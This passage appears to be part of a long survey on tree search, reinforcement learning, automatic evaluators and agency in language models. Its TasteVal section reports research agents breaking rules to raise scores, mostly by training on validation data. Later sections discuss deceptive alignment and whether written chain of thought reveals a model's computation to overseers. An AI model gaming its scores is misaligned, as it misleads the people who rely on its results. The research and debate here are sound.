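*DeepSearch* (2025), which builds MCTS into reinforcement learning on checkable answers, provides stronger evidence that tree search can be useful in training. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95 per cent on a set of mathematics tests, 1.25 percentage points above the previous best model of its size. Training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extending ordinary reinforcement learning.

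### New ability or likelier samples?

Reinforcement learning clearly improves a model's first answer. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model would have found after enough tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts (its coverage). They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then solved more. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The patterns were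 similar for programming and visual problems, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

Training can improve the first answer and reduce coverage over many attempts at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and training raises A to 90 per cent but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But the trained model never solves B, so its coverage cannot exceed 50 per cent, and the base model's expected coverage overtakes it at 14 attempts.

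Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover.

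Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among the base model's most likely outputs. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from 16 responses to each of two problems.

Distillation from a stronger model gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k. DeepSeek saw a similar advantage on AIME 2024, where a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent and one of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0. A model can evidently learn from another model's correct solutions to solve problems it would rarely or never solve on its own.

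If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model's output distribution, a program should be able to do the same without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by sampling whole texts in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the text and α is greater than 1, so that likely texts become even more likely.

Power sampling raises the probability of each whole text to a power α, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a text can begin with A, which leads to one full text with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. The matching low temperature squares the totals instead, giving A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B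 is more likely. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one very likely text over a step that leads to many less likely ones.

Nobody can add up p^α over all possible texts, so the program approximates it. It writes a passage, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything from there and compares the two versions. If it writes new versions by plain sampling, it accepts one with probability

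min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^(α−1))

With α = 4, the procedure always accepts a version likelier than the current one, and accepts a version half as likely an eighth of the time. This is similar to a Loom user returning to an earlier fork, except that the model's probabilities, rather than a person's judgment, determine which version is kept.

Karan and Du reported that this nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems like those GRPO had trained on, and beat it on programming problems outside that training. Its samples also varied more. Later work made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is most uncertain.

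The method looks weaker on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues gave it the same length limit as the other methods and found that it improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points, still about 8 to 12 points short of reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, where 13.1 per cent of its responses ended in repetition, compared with 6.7 per cent for plain sampling, as one would expect from a method that favours probable text.

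Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. They also tried smaller interventions on the same 120 AIME problems:

| What wrote the solution | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model, plain sampling | 10.0% |
| Base model, power sampling at selected points | 9.8% |
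| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's own first choice wherever the two differed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's first choice wherever the two differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model throughout | 19.3% |

The base model could complete most of a task itself once another model had made a few decisions for it, much as a Loom user can redirect a text by typing a word or two. That supports Yue and colleagues' view that the base model already had the necessary abilities. But the base model's own probabilities did not identify the right decisions, so the trained model had learned something that sharpening could not provide.

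*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues and argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can extend a model beyond its base. A possible explanation is that under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier ones may bring the first successes within reach. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and thought that longer training, better exploration and interaction with an environment might change the result. Their experiments do not establish a limit for larger models with far more training.

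The base model's wider coverage helps only if a selector can recognise the one right answer among 256. Without such a selector, a model that is usually right the first time is more useful.

### The loss of diversity

Training that makes good answers more likely also makes them more alike. Training on raters' preferences narrows a model's output, as users of InstructGPT noticed, and training on checkable rewards can do the same. Zhang and colleagues found that in 16 responses to an AIME problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model produced 3.2 and consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem".

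One cause is that attempts earn no reward for being different. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 8 per cent of its attempts and by an unusual one in 2 per cent. A group of 16 attempts will lack the unusual method 72 per cent of the time and the common one only 26 per cent. When only the common method appears, training makes it more likely and everything else less likely, including the unusual method. The unusual method is then even less likely to appear in the next group, and it can eventually disappear even if it never produced a wrong answer.

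A reader choosing among 3.2 distinct openings supplies at most 1.7 bits of information, compared with about 4 bits for 15.6, so they have less influence on the text for the same amount of reading. Later passages can still differ, but a reader who wants an unusual approach has to type it in, because generating more candidates will mostly repeat the same openings.

A search program wastes computation on nearly identical candidates that fail in the same way. PUCT makes this worse by favouring the continuations that the model already generates most often. A better evaluator can't help if every candidate contains the same mistake.

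Raising the temperature recovers only part of the variety. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 solutions per question instead of eight during training also helped a little. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made coverage at 128 attempts much worse.

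With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed decoding that Zhang and colleagues used, in which the base model borrows tokens, solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, while the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. Mixed decoding has to run both models at every token, so it used more computation for the same number of attempts.

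## How well automatic evaluators replace human judgement

A program can take over more of a person's judgement when the goal is easier to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but it can only predict whether readers will like a story. Experiments fall in between, because a program can measure the result but someone still has to decide what it means and what to try next.

### Proofs

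On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

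Many of the papers came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A checking program accepts a Lean proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Four days after the release, 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof.

The proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, even on problems so hard that the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With a less strict verifier, wrong answers make up a growing share of those accepted as the problems get harder. A developer using a proof checker can therefore keep generating proofs without worrying that convincing mistakes will accumulate. Results without a Lean proof need another kind of review, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

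A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, since the checker would also accept a correct proof of a different theorem. This takes much less work than checking the proof. For example, one of the most important papers shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the function.

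The amount of search behind these papers is only partly known. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* report that almost all of them came from one agent that received one prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that they took 88 hours. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result in the October release took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000, which is far too little for 10,000 agents.

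A single prompt means nobody steered the model towards the proof, but the model could still have searched. It may have tried and abandoned many approaches in one long chain of thought, as R1-Zero did on a smaller scale, or made several attempts in parallel and kept one. The compute estimate fits both possibilities. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the others, outsiders can't tell how the model divided its effort, or how OpenAI chose which manuscripts to release when there was no Lean proof. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation.

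It is also unclear whether Lean guided the search. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents an earlier set of results for which people and the model first wrote up the arguments, and the model then translated them into Lean. There, Lean confirmed only finished proofs, like an evaluator in best-of-n sampling, whereas a tree search would require it to score partial ones.

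Correctness is also only part of what mathematicians look for in a proof. *Scientific American* expected them to need months to find out whether the new proofs contain important ideas or mostly recombine existing techniques. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks the ideas will lead to further results, some of them practical, if mathematicians understand them. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, unless people are happy to leave that to AI models too. A Lean certificate doesn't show which of the 372 results are worth the effort of understanding.

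### Searching over programs

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so programmers rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to include. In data analysis and machine learning, developers usually measure how accurately a program predicts data it was not trained on. A search can use this accuracy as a numerical score for every program it tries.

AIDE, a system the company Weco AI described in 2025, builds a tree in which every node is a complete program. A language model drafts a few programs, and AIDE runs and scores them. The model then either repairs a program that crashed or improves the one with the best score, and AIDE adds the new version to the tree as a child of the old one. In a test on 75 past machine-learning competitions, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model did well enough for a medal in about 17 per cent.

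Google researchers presented a similar system for scientific software in 2025, with a selection rule based on PUCT. It found 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, also from 2025, searches over whole experiments, from a first working version to tests of which components matter. No single number can rank all of these, so a language model reads the results and charts and picks the best node. The system also writes papers about its findings, but people still chose which ones to submit. The team sent three to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement, where human reviewers judged them. One received scores above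 the average needed for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

Even an objective measurement can mislead a search that uses it many times. Suppose 100 programs all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the system tests each on a fresh set of 2,000 examples. The standard error of each measurement is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

The highest of 100 such measurements is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winning program appears to be 82.2 per cent accurate even though it is no better than the others. The effect is smaller if all the programs are tested on the same examples, because their errors overlap. Researchers can measure the winner's accuracy without this bias by testing it on data not used in the search. But they also need someone or something to notice during the search that a two-point gain may be luck.

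### Choosing experiments: TasteVal

Systems such as AIDE both choose what to try and write the code, so a good result could come from either skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments separately. The model under test acts as the "Researcher", which describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to do next. A "Coder" agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8 in every trial, writes and runs the code. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Other models monitor the messages in both directions, partly to make sure the Researcher doesn't leave research decisions to the Coder.

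TasteVal has eight tasks in areas such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the solutions, but they published an example that isn't part of the test. It gives the Researcher about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and asks for the best 500 million on which to train a small model. All nine languages count equally in the score, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating all the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether that is better than using less Zulu, and how much low-quality text to remove.

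Each attempt may use one H100 AI processor for up to 40 hours of computation within 120 hours of real time. After an experiment, the Researcher sees the score on a validation set, but a separate test set determines the final result.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

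Jaffe and Sherburn compare attempts by the computation needed to reach the same score. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert finishes with after 40, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, they look up when the expert passed the model's final score. If the expert passed it after 10 hours and the model needed all 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They then average the multipliers over six runs per task and over all tasks.

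Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed less than half as much processor time as the best experts to reach the same score. The multiplier does not mean that its final results were 2.3 times as good, or that two processors could have replaced one fast researcher, since the experiments ran one after another. It combines a comparison of Opus 5.5 with the earlier Opus 5.0 and a comparison of Opus 5.0 with the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn did this because a direct comparison ignores how far a model goes beyond the experts' best score. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

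The interval is wide because the multipliers vary greatly between tasks. Still, the comparison gave the human side an advantage by counting only its best attempt while averaging the model's six runs. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. The models' speed at finding good solutions has therefore improved faster than the quality of their final solutions.

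### What the experts still did better

The transcripts show a weakness in how Claude Fable 5.1 judged results. It rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time and were more willing to abandon an idea halfway through.

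TasteVal also measured how well models predict an experiment's score before anyone runs it. Reliable predictions would let a Researcher skip experiments that are bound to fail, much as a value model lets a tree search abandon bad branches before completing them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempts. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in that attempt. On this scale, guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models' average error was about halfway between these two figures.

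All these results depend on the Researcher having a clear score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the validation data and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. But the drops are large, and these versions test the part of research that an evaluator normally handles. Both models made their own test sets to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which was often a poor guide.

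A model can raise an explicit score by breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn had an agent based on Opus 5.5 audit every run, then manually checked the submissions it flagged. The most common violation was training on the validation set. None of the final submissions from the leading models was flagged. Unflagged submissions were not reviewed by people, so any cheating the agent missed would still count as a good result.

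Hardly any of the successful work was original. Another model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found none with a component absent from the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, and only 8 per cent changed the structure of an existing method, so there is little sign that people were more inventive under these conditions. Unusual ideas may be too risky when there are only 40 hours to test them.

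TasteVal doesn't test the choice of a research problem. A benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closer, because judges choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Its developers selected 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would match the benchmark's labels on only 77 per cent of them. Choosing a project and choosing the next experiment may be separate skills, so a high score on TasteVal doesn't show that a model can recognise which project researchers would prefer.

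### Stories

Fiction has no validation set, so developers measure a judge by how often it agrees with readers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses the votes of Reddit users on stories posted there. It contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and another 2,480 for testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the general-purpose models tested as judges, choosing the readers' favourite in 73 per cent of the test pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

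Reward models trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78 per cent, whether they scored each story using the Bradley–Terry formula or wrote out an assessment before choosing. In a separate study, the reward models' preferences also matched human readers' choices among new stories written by language models. Much stronger general-purpose models have come out since early 2025, so the 73 per cent is out of date as a measure of the best available judge.

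Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on edits by professional writers, who had corrected clichés, awkward phrases and unnecessary explanation in AI-written passages. Unlike readers' votes, these edits show what was wrong with a text. The model learned to score each edited passage above the original. It agreed with human judgements in 74 per cent of cases on a benchmark made from several collections of writing, while leading language models did little better than chance. The researchers then used their model to choose among several revisions of a text. Experienced writers preferred its choice in 66 per cent of comparisons, and in 72 per cent when the model's scores differed by a large amount.

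A newer method, *EnGRICH* (2026), trains judges on people's written critiques as well as their choices. Its tests include the LitBench pairs and part of the benchmark by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The judge compares each pair of stories twice, in opposite orders, because a model may favour whichever text comes first. Averaging the two results easily corrects for this. A preference for a certain kind of story is harder to detect, especially if most of the raters share it.

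How useful is a judge that agrees with readers 78 per cent of the time? If quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, there is a simple answer. Let a be the rate of agreement on random pairs. Choosing the judge's favourite among n texts then brings a fraction

ρ = sin(π(a − ½))

of the improvement that a perfect judge would bring. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

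| Agreement on pairs | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 73% | 66% |
| 78% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% |

By this estimate, a judge at LitBench's level is quite useful for picking a story that many people will enjoy. It would probably do worse in a tool like Loom. The LitBench stories are finished works by different people, whereas the candidates at a fork are unfinished passages by one model that often differ only slightly. The judge's errors stay about as large while the differences in quality shrink, so it agrees with human readers less often. Someone who relies on the judge at 20 forks in a row also has 20 chances to follow a worse branch.

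### Searching for a surprising plot

COS(M+O)S, which Tobias Materzok presented in 2025, applies Monte Carlo tree search to story plots. A small language model proposes what might happen next, and a value model scores each development. The score is highest for moderate surprise and falls if the plot stops making sense. This avoids the repetitive text that comes from searching for the most probable continuation, without rewarding nonsense for being unexpected. Materzok then trained the small model on the developments that scored well.

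In a small test, between 67 and 77 per cent of participants preferred high-scoring developments to low-scoring ones. GPT-4o rated the plots from the 3-billion-parameter model nearly as highly as those from a 70-billion-parameter model, although Materzok still considered their quality modest. The test with readers shows that the value model can separate good developments from bad ones. A writer using a branching tool usually rejects the bad ones at a glance and spends more time on the harder task of choosing among the good ones.

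Moderate surprise is also a general rule, and writers depart from it for good reasons. They may want the reader to see a disaster coming for three chapters, or to meet one event that nothing has prepared them for. The right amount of surprise depends on the plan for the rest of the story, and the value model doesn't have that plan.

### One writer and the average reader

The same problem affects any judge trained on many people's preferences. Suppose a writer agrees with the average reader about 65 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the correlation between their tastes is 0.45. If the judge knows about the writer's taste only through the average reader's, the two correlations multiply:

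0.77 × 0.45 ≈ 0.35

For this writer, the judge's choices bring only about a third of the improvement the writer could get by reading all the candidates and choosing personally. The judge and the writer would agree on about 61 per cent of pairs. The 65 per cent is an assumption, and a writer with popular taste would lose much less. But a judge can score high on LitBench and still differ greatly from an individual writer, and the mismatch will be greatest for writers who are trying something unusual.

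Developers can reduce the mismatch by training a judge on one writer's past choices, which tools such as coloom now record. A writer who makes 20 choices a session would produce 2,000 examples in 100 sessions, about the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to do clearly better than chance. A judge that starts from a model trained on other people's preferences might need fewer. The examples would also come from different projects, and a passage the writer rejected as too sentimental for a satire might have suited a memoir.

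Purposes change within a project too. A writer can tell a general-purpose language model that the story has become a comedy and ask it to judge by that standard, whereas a reward model that gives only a number usually has to learn a new standard from new examples. With either one, the writer first needs to know what has changed. The poetry student in the study by Ye and colleagues could say what was wrong with the AI poems only after reading many of them. An automatic judge that filtered out the bad poems first would have removed the ones the student learned from.

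## Who sets the goal once the human selector is gone

An automatic judge can choose the branch at every fork in place of a writer, but the purpose of the text still has to come from somewhere. Separating selection, steering and agency helps identify its source.

### Selection, steering and agency

Selection is choosing among options that already exist. Steering is making a series of choices that move a process towards some outcome, and correcting it when it drifts. Agency here means steering towards one's own goals. An autonomous agent does this with little human direction.

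Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a similar distinction between selection and what he calls control. A selection process, such as a standard optimisation algorithm, can try an option, score it and try another. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path. Each decision changes what is possible afterwards, and the full result is known only when it is too late to choose differently.

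Best-of-n sampling is selection. A thermostat is control without selection, since it turns on the heating when the room is cold without comparing alternatives. A Loom session combines both. The person selects a branch at each fork, and these choices steer the whole session because the model continues from the chosen text. Unlike a guided missile, the person can also return to an earlier fork.

A chess program combines selection and control in another way. Every move counts in a real game, so playing is control, but the program finds each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. He considers the result clearly agent-like, but suspects that things become agent-like before that point. A tree search over drafts of an essay is mostly selection, since only the final draft leaves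 the program. A program that searches over plans, carries out the best one, checks the result and searches again is much closer to the chess program.

### Is the human the only one steering?

According to Kees and Janus, a base model predicts what comes next and never deliberately steers a text. It won't give a less accurate prediction to bring about a particular ending. An agent's preferences, by contrast, coordinate many small steps that would each achieve little alone. In a cyborg, they write, all this coordination comes from the person, so "the human is the only one steering". They add in a footnote that the human and the AI together function as an agent. The two statements are compatible if the pair acts as an agent and the person supplies its goals.

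One reader of *Cyborgism* thought the claim captures an important truth but is false unless qualified. The reader argued that steering also happens inside the model's own steps, since characters in the generated text sometimes appear to pursue goals and the model has absorbed human values from its training data. The reader still expected cyborgism to strengthen human agency for at least a decade, but wanted to know how the balance would shift as models improved.

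The model determines most of the text. A person who chooses among four candidates for each of 20 passages supplies at most 40 bits. If each passage has 50 tokens and the branching factor is 3, the uncertainty in the 1,000 tokens is about 1,585 bits, and the random draws settle nearly all of it.

A person can steer the text while doing very little of the work of producing it, so a better test is whether anything besides the person brings the text back to the same goal after a disturbance. Kees and Janus describe goal-directed behaviour as a process that reaches the same end despite being disturbed. Base models usually don't behave this way, and a small change to the prompt can lead to a completely different text. There are local exceptions, such as a character who wants revenge and may return to it after a digression, though the person can end this by choosing another branch.

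The claim is much weaker for post-trained models. Kees and Janus themselves write that everything a person gets from such a model passes through its preferences and biases. When someone uses a branching tool with a chatbot model, those preferences and biases may therefore influence where the text goes, and the person may not notice because all the candidates lean the same way.

David Krueger raised a more basic problem in the comments: nobody knows how to tell whether a person has kept control of the cyborg they have become part of. Nicholas Kees Dupuis agreed that an answer seemed critical, since the whole point was to build systems in which the human stays fully in control, but he did not offer a test for this. The essay lists a formal account of agency as future work and warns that researchers could build systems in which the human is not the source of agency. Another commenter expected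 such a failure to look less like a power struggle and more like a set of goals that neither the person nor the model had before.

The model can also affect what the person wants. Even Janus admitted to being affected by generated text that felt true. A person could make every choice in a session and still end up with an aim that the text had suggested. Books and conversations change people's aims too, so this doesn't prove that the person lost control, but counting who made the choices isn't enough to show who set the goal.

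### One tree, four selectors

Suppose a town council wants a leaflet about coping with a long power cut. A base model writes four candidates for each of the leaflet's 20 passages, and a selector picks one. The selector could be a random picker, a council employee, a model trained on that employee's past choices, or a fixed test that rewards short sentences and items from a checklist, including an emergency phone number.

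Two things go wrong with the original plan. Halfway through, the council decides the leaflet should mainly address people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home, and in a later passage the model invents a phone number.

| Selector | Source of the goal | Can the goal change midway? | Who notices the invented number? | Who can stop the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picker | None beyond the opening text | There is none to change | Nobody | Anyone supervising the run |
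| Employee | The council and the employee | Yes, at the next fork | The employee, if they check it | The employee, at any fork |
| Model trained on past choices | The employee's earlier judgements | Only with new examples or instructions | Probably nobody | Anyone supervising the run |
| Fixed test | Whoever wrote the test | Only if someone rewrites it | Nobody, and the number earns a point | Anyone supervising the run |

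The random picker is a useful baseline because choosing one of four samples at random produces each possible text with the same probability as taking a single sample. The program's 20 choices therefore don't steer the text. The leaflet may still read as if it had a purpose, because the opening text and the model's training give it one.

The employee may miss the invented number too, especially after reading 80 passages. But only the employee can notice a kind of problem nobody listed in advance. Janus argues that long, open-ended use makes people good at this, because they learn what to expect from a model and recognise when it does something else. Janus says this is how users noticed mode collapse. That is one experienced user's testimony, and an employee who uses the tool twice a year would have much less experience to draw on.

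The trained model learns the employee's goals only indirectly. If the employee used to write short stories with the tool, the model may have learned to favour vivid invented details, which would be wrong for the leaflet. Nobody can read the standard it applies from its weights. The model can also keep applying that standard after the employee has changed their mind or left the council. Kees and Janus proposed training personal models on people's interaction data so that the models would work more smoothly with them, and noted that doing this carelessly could make the models more agentic.

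The fixed test's goal is the easiest to inspect. Anyone who reads the checklist can see that it requires a phone number but not a working one, and can correct it before the next run. Until someone does, the program will make the same mistake at every fork where that requirement applies.

Someone can stop any of these programs, but when everyone is busy, the automatic ones keep running, while the employee's process halts until the employee makes another choice. A commenter on *Cyborgism* pointed out that Amdahl's law therefore also limits the damage a cyborg can do.

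### More autonomous, or only faster

The council could make the employee faster without making the system more autonomous by buying a quicker generator, removing duplicate candidates or having a program rank the candidates. The employee would still set the direction, provided they read enough to reject the top-ranked candidate, or all four.

Replacing the employee with the random picker lets the process run unattended, but it doesn't create an agent, because the program has no goal. The fixed test does add autonomy. With it, the program steers the text towards a goal for 20 steps without help, although a person chose that goal and can read it. The trained model adds more autonomy, since it can judge a text even when nobody has written down a standard for it.

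A system becomes even more autonomous when it creates its own standard. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in TasteVal, some of the models made their own test sets. *The Compleat Cybornaut* lists agency, planning and forming goals as the parts of AI that people should keep for themselves. That list would include deciding what the leaflet is for, but not choosing the better of two paragraphs.

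The number of steps between human checks also matters. If the employee reviews each passage, a bad choice affects only that passage, but if they see only the finished leaflet, the selector has already made 20 choices that build on one another. Best-of-n adds less autonomy than tree search, however large n is, because the program chooses only once. Kees and Janus similarly suggested that parallel work might be safer to hand over than serial thinking, which seemed to them to require a lot of agency.

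### The guided missile

People disagree about whether this added autonomy is dangerous. Kees and Janus explain their worry with the example of a missile. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or the system that aims it, but can't predict the wind exactly, which limits accuracy. Installing a computer that adjusts the missile's course in flight overcomes this limit. A small amount of goal-directed behaviour makes the missile much more useful, and each further addition makes it less like a tool and more like an agent.

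Kees and Janus don't think a developer can avoid this by pointing out that the system was built without reinforcement learning or needs approval before it acts. If the system does an agent's work, the developer has probably built an agent in a new way.

Kees and Janus considered GPT models relatively harmless because they lacked goals, lost the thread of long documents, had little contact with current reality and behaved erratically. Tree search can reduce each of these limitations. An evaluator supplies a goal. Backtracking keeps one bad passage from spoiling the rest, which makes long outputs more coherent and reliable. Tests bring in information from outside the text. Developers can add all of this without retraining the model. Selecting at every step would raise the chance of success just as much if the steps led to something harmful.

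The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a missile changes the world as it flies and a rejected paragraph does not. A program that searches over leaflets has a target but cannot pursue it after the run ends. On this view, the danger begins when someone connects the search to actions, a decision that people can control separately.

That reply works for leaflets but less well for the most useful kinds of search. AIDE, for example, has to run each program to find out how good it is, so every branch involves an action. A developer can confine these actions to an isolated computer, but then the safety comes from the confinement rather than from searching over text.

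### The case for search that people can read

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that ARC Evals, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, should publish more of what it learned about language model agents, which are programs that call a language model many times and combine the results. Christiano considers these agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because people can understand both the individual tasks and the text that passes between them.

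Christiano gives several reasons. Such an agent pursues a goal through steps that a person would approve of, so a developer doesn't have to write down a measurable goal that the system might exploit. Breaking up a task also makes it easier to see what the system is doing and gives people more places to intervene. Finally, a good agent program can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thinks this reduces the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding other goals, because he ties that risk to the complexity of the model trained as a single unit.

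Christiano also objected to the proposal to leave the models' faults alone. He argued that if companies spend billions on larger models and neglect the programs around them, a small investment in those programs could later cause a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, when he thought time would be more valuable. He wasn't confident about the net effect, and advised against speeding up work on agents as a way to improve safety.

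The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Kees and Janus compare a model with a search program to the same model without one, and the version with search is clearly closer to an agent. Christiano compares the model with search to a larger model of equal ability, whose extra ability is hidden in its weights. Both can be right, but search improves safety in Christiano's sense only if developers use it instead of a stronger model. If they add it to their strongest model, they get a more capable agent that also has hidden abilities.

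His argument about approved steps also doesn't cover searches in which a program keeps whatever scores highest. Such a program has the measurable goal he hoped to avoid, and it can exploit errors in the score. In 2023 he thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Some research agents in TasteVal have since broken the rules to raise their scores.

The most serious difficulty is that search moves into the model. The log of an external search accurately records the candidates the program considered, their scores and which ones it kept. It doesn't show why the model proposed those candidates or why a learned evaluator preferred one of them, but people can see what was selected without trusting the model. Once developers train the results of search into a model such as R1, the model searches in its chain of thought. The model then writes the record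 itself, and the record's value depends on how well it matches the computation behind the answer.

### How much written reasoning reveals

The structure of a transformer, the standard type of language model, gives a reason to expect some match. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) starts from how a transformer passes information forward. While producing one token, it can do a great deal of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. To carry out a longer sequence, it has to write tokens and read them back.

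They measure the longest sequence of simple operations that can take place between two readable points. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the upper limit is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length adds only 20 to the limit. Other designs have no such restriction. With L layers and D numbers in each internal vector, the limit grows roughly as L(log T + log D) for a transformer and (L + T) log D for a recurrent network, which passes hidden information from token to token. For 50 layers, 100,000 tokens and D = 4,096, the second expression is about 800 times as large as the first. The expressions leave out constants, and a network may not use all the depth available to it, but they show how much a change of design could matter.

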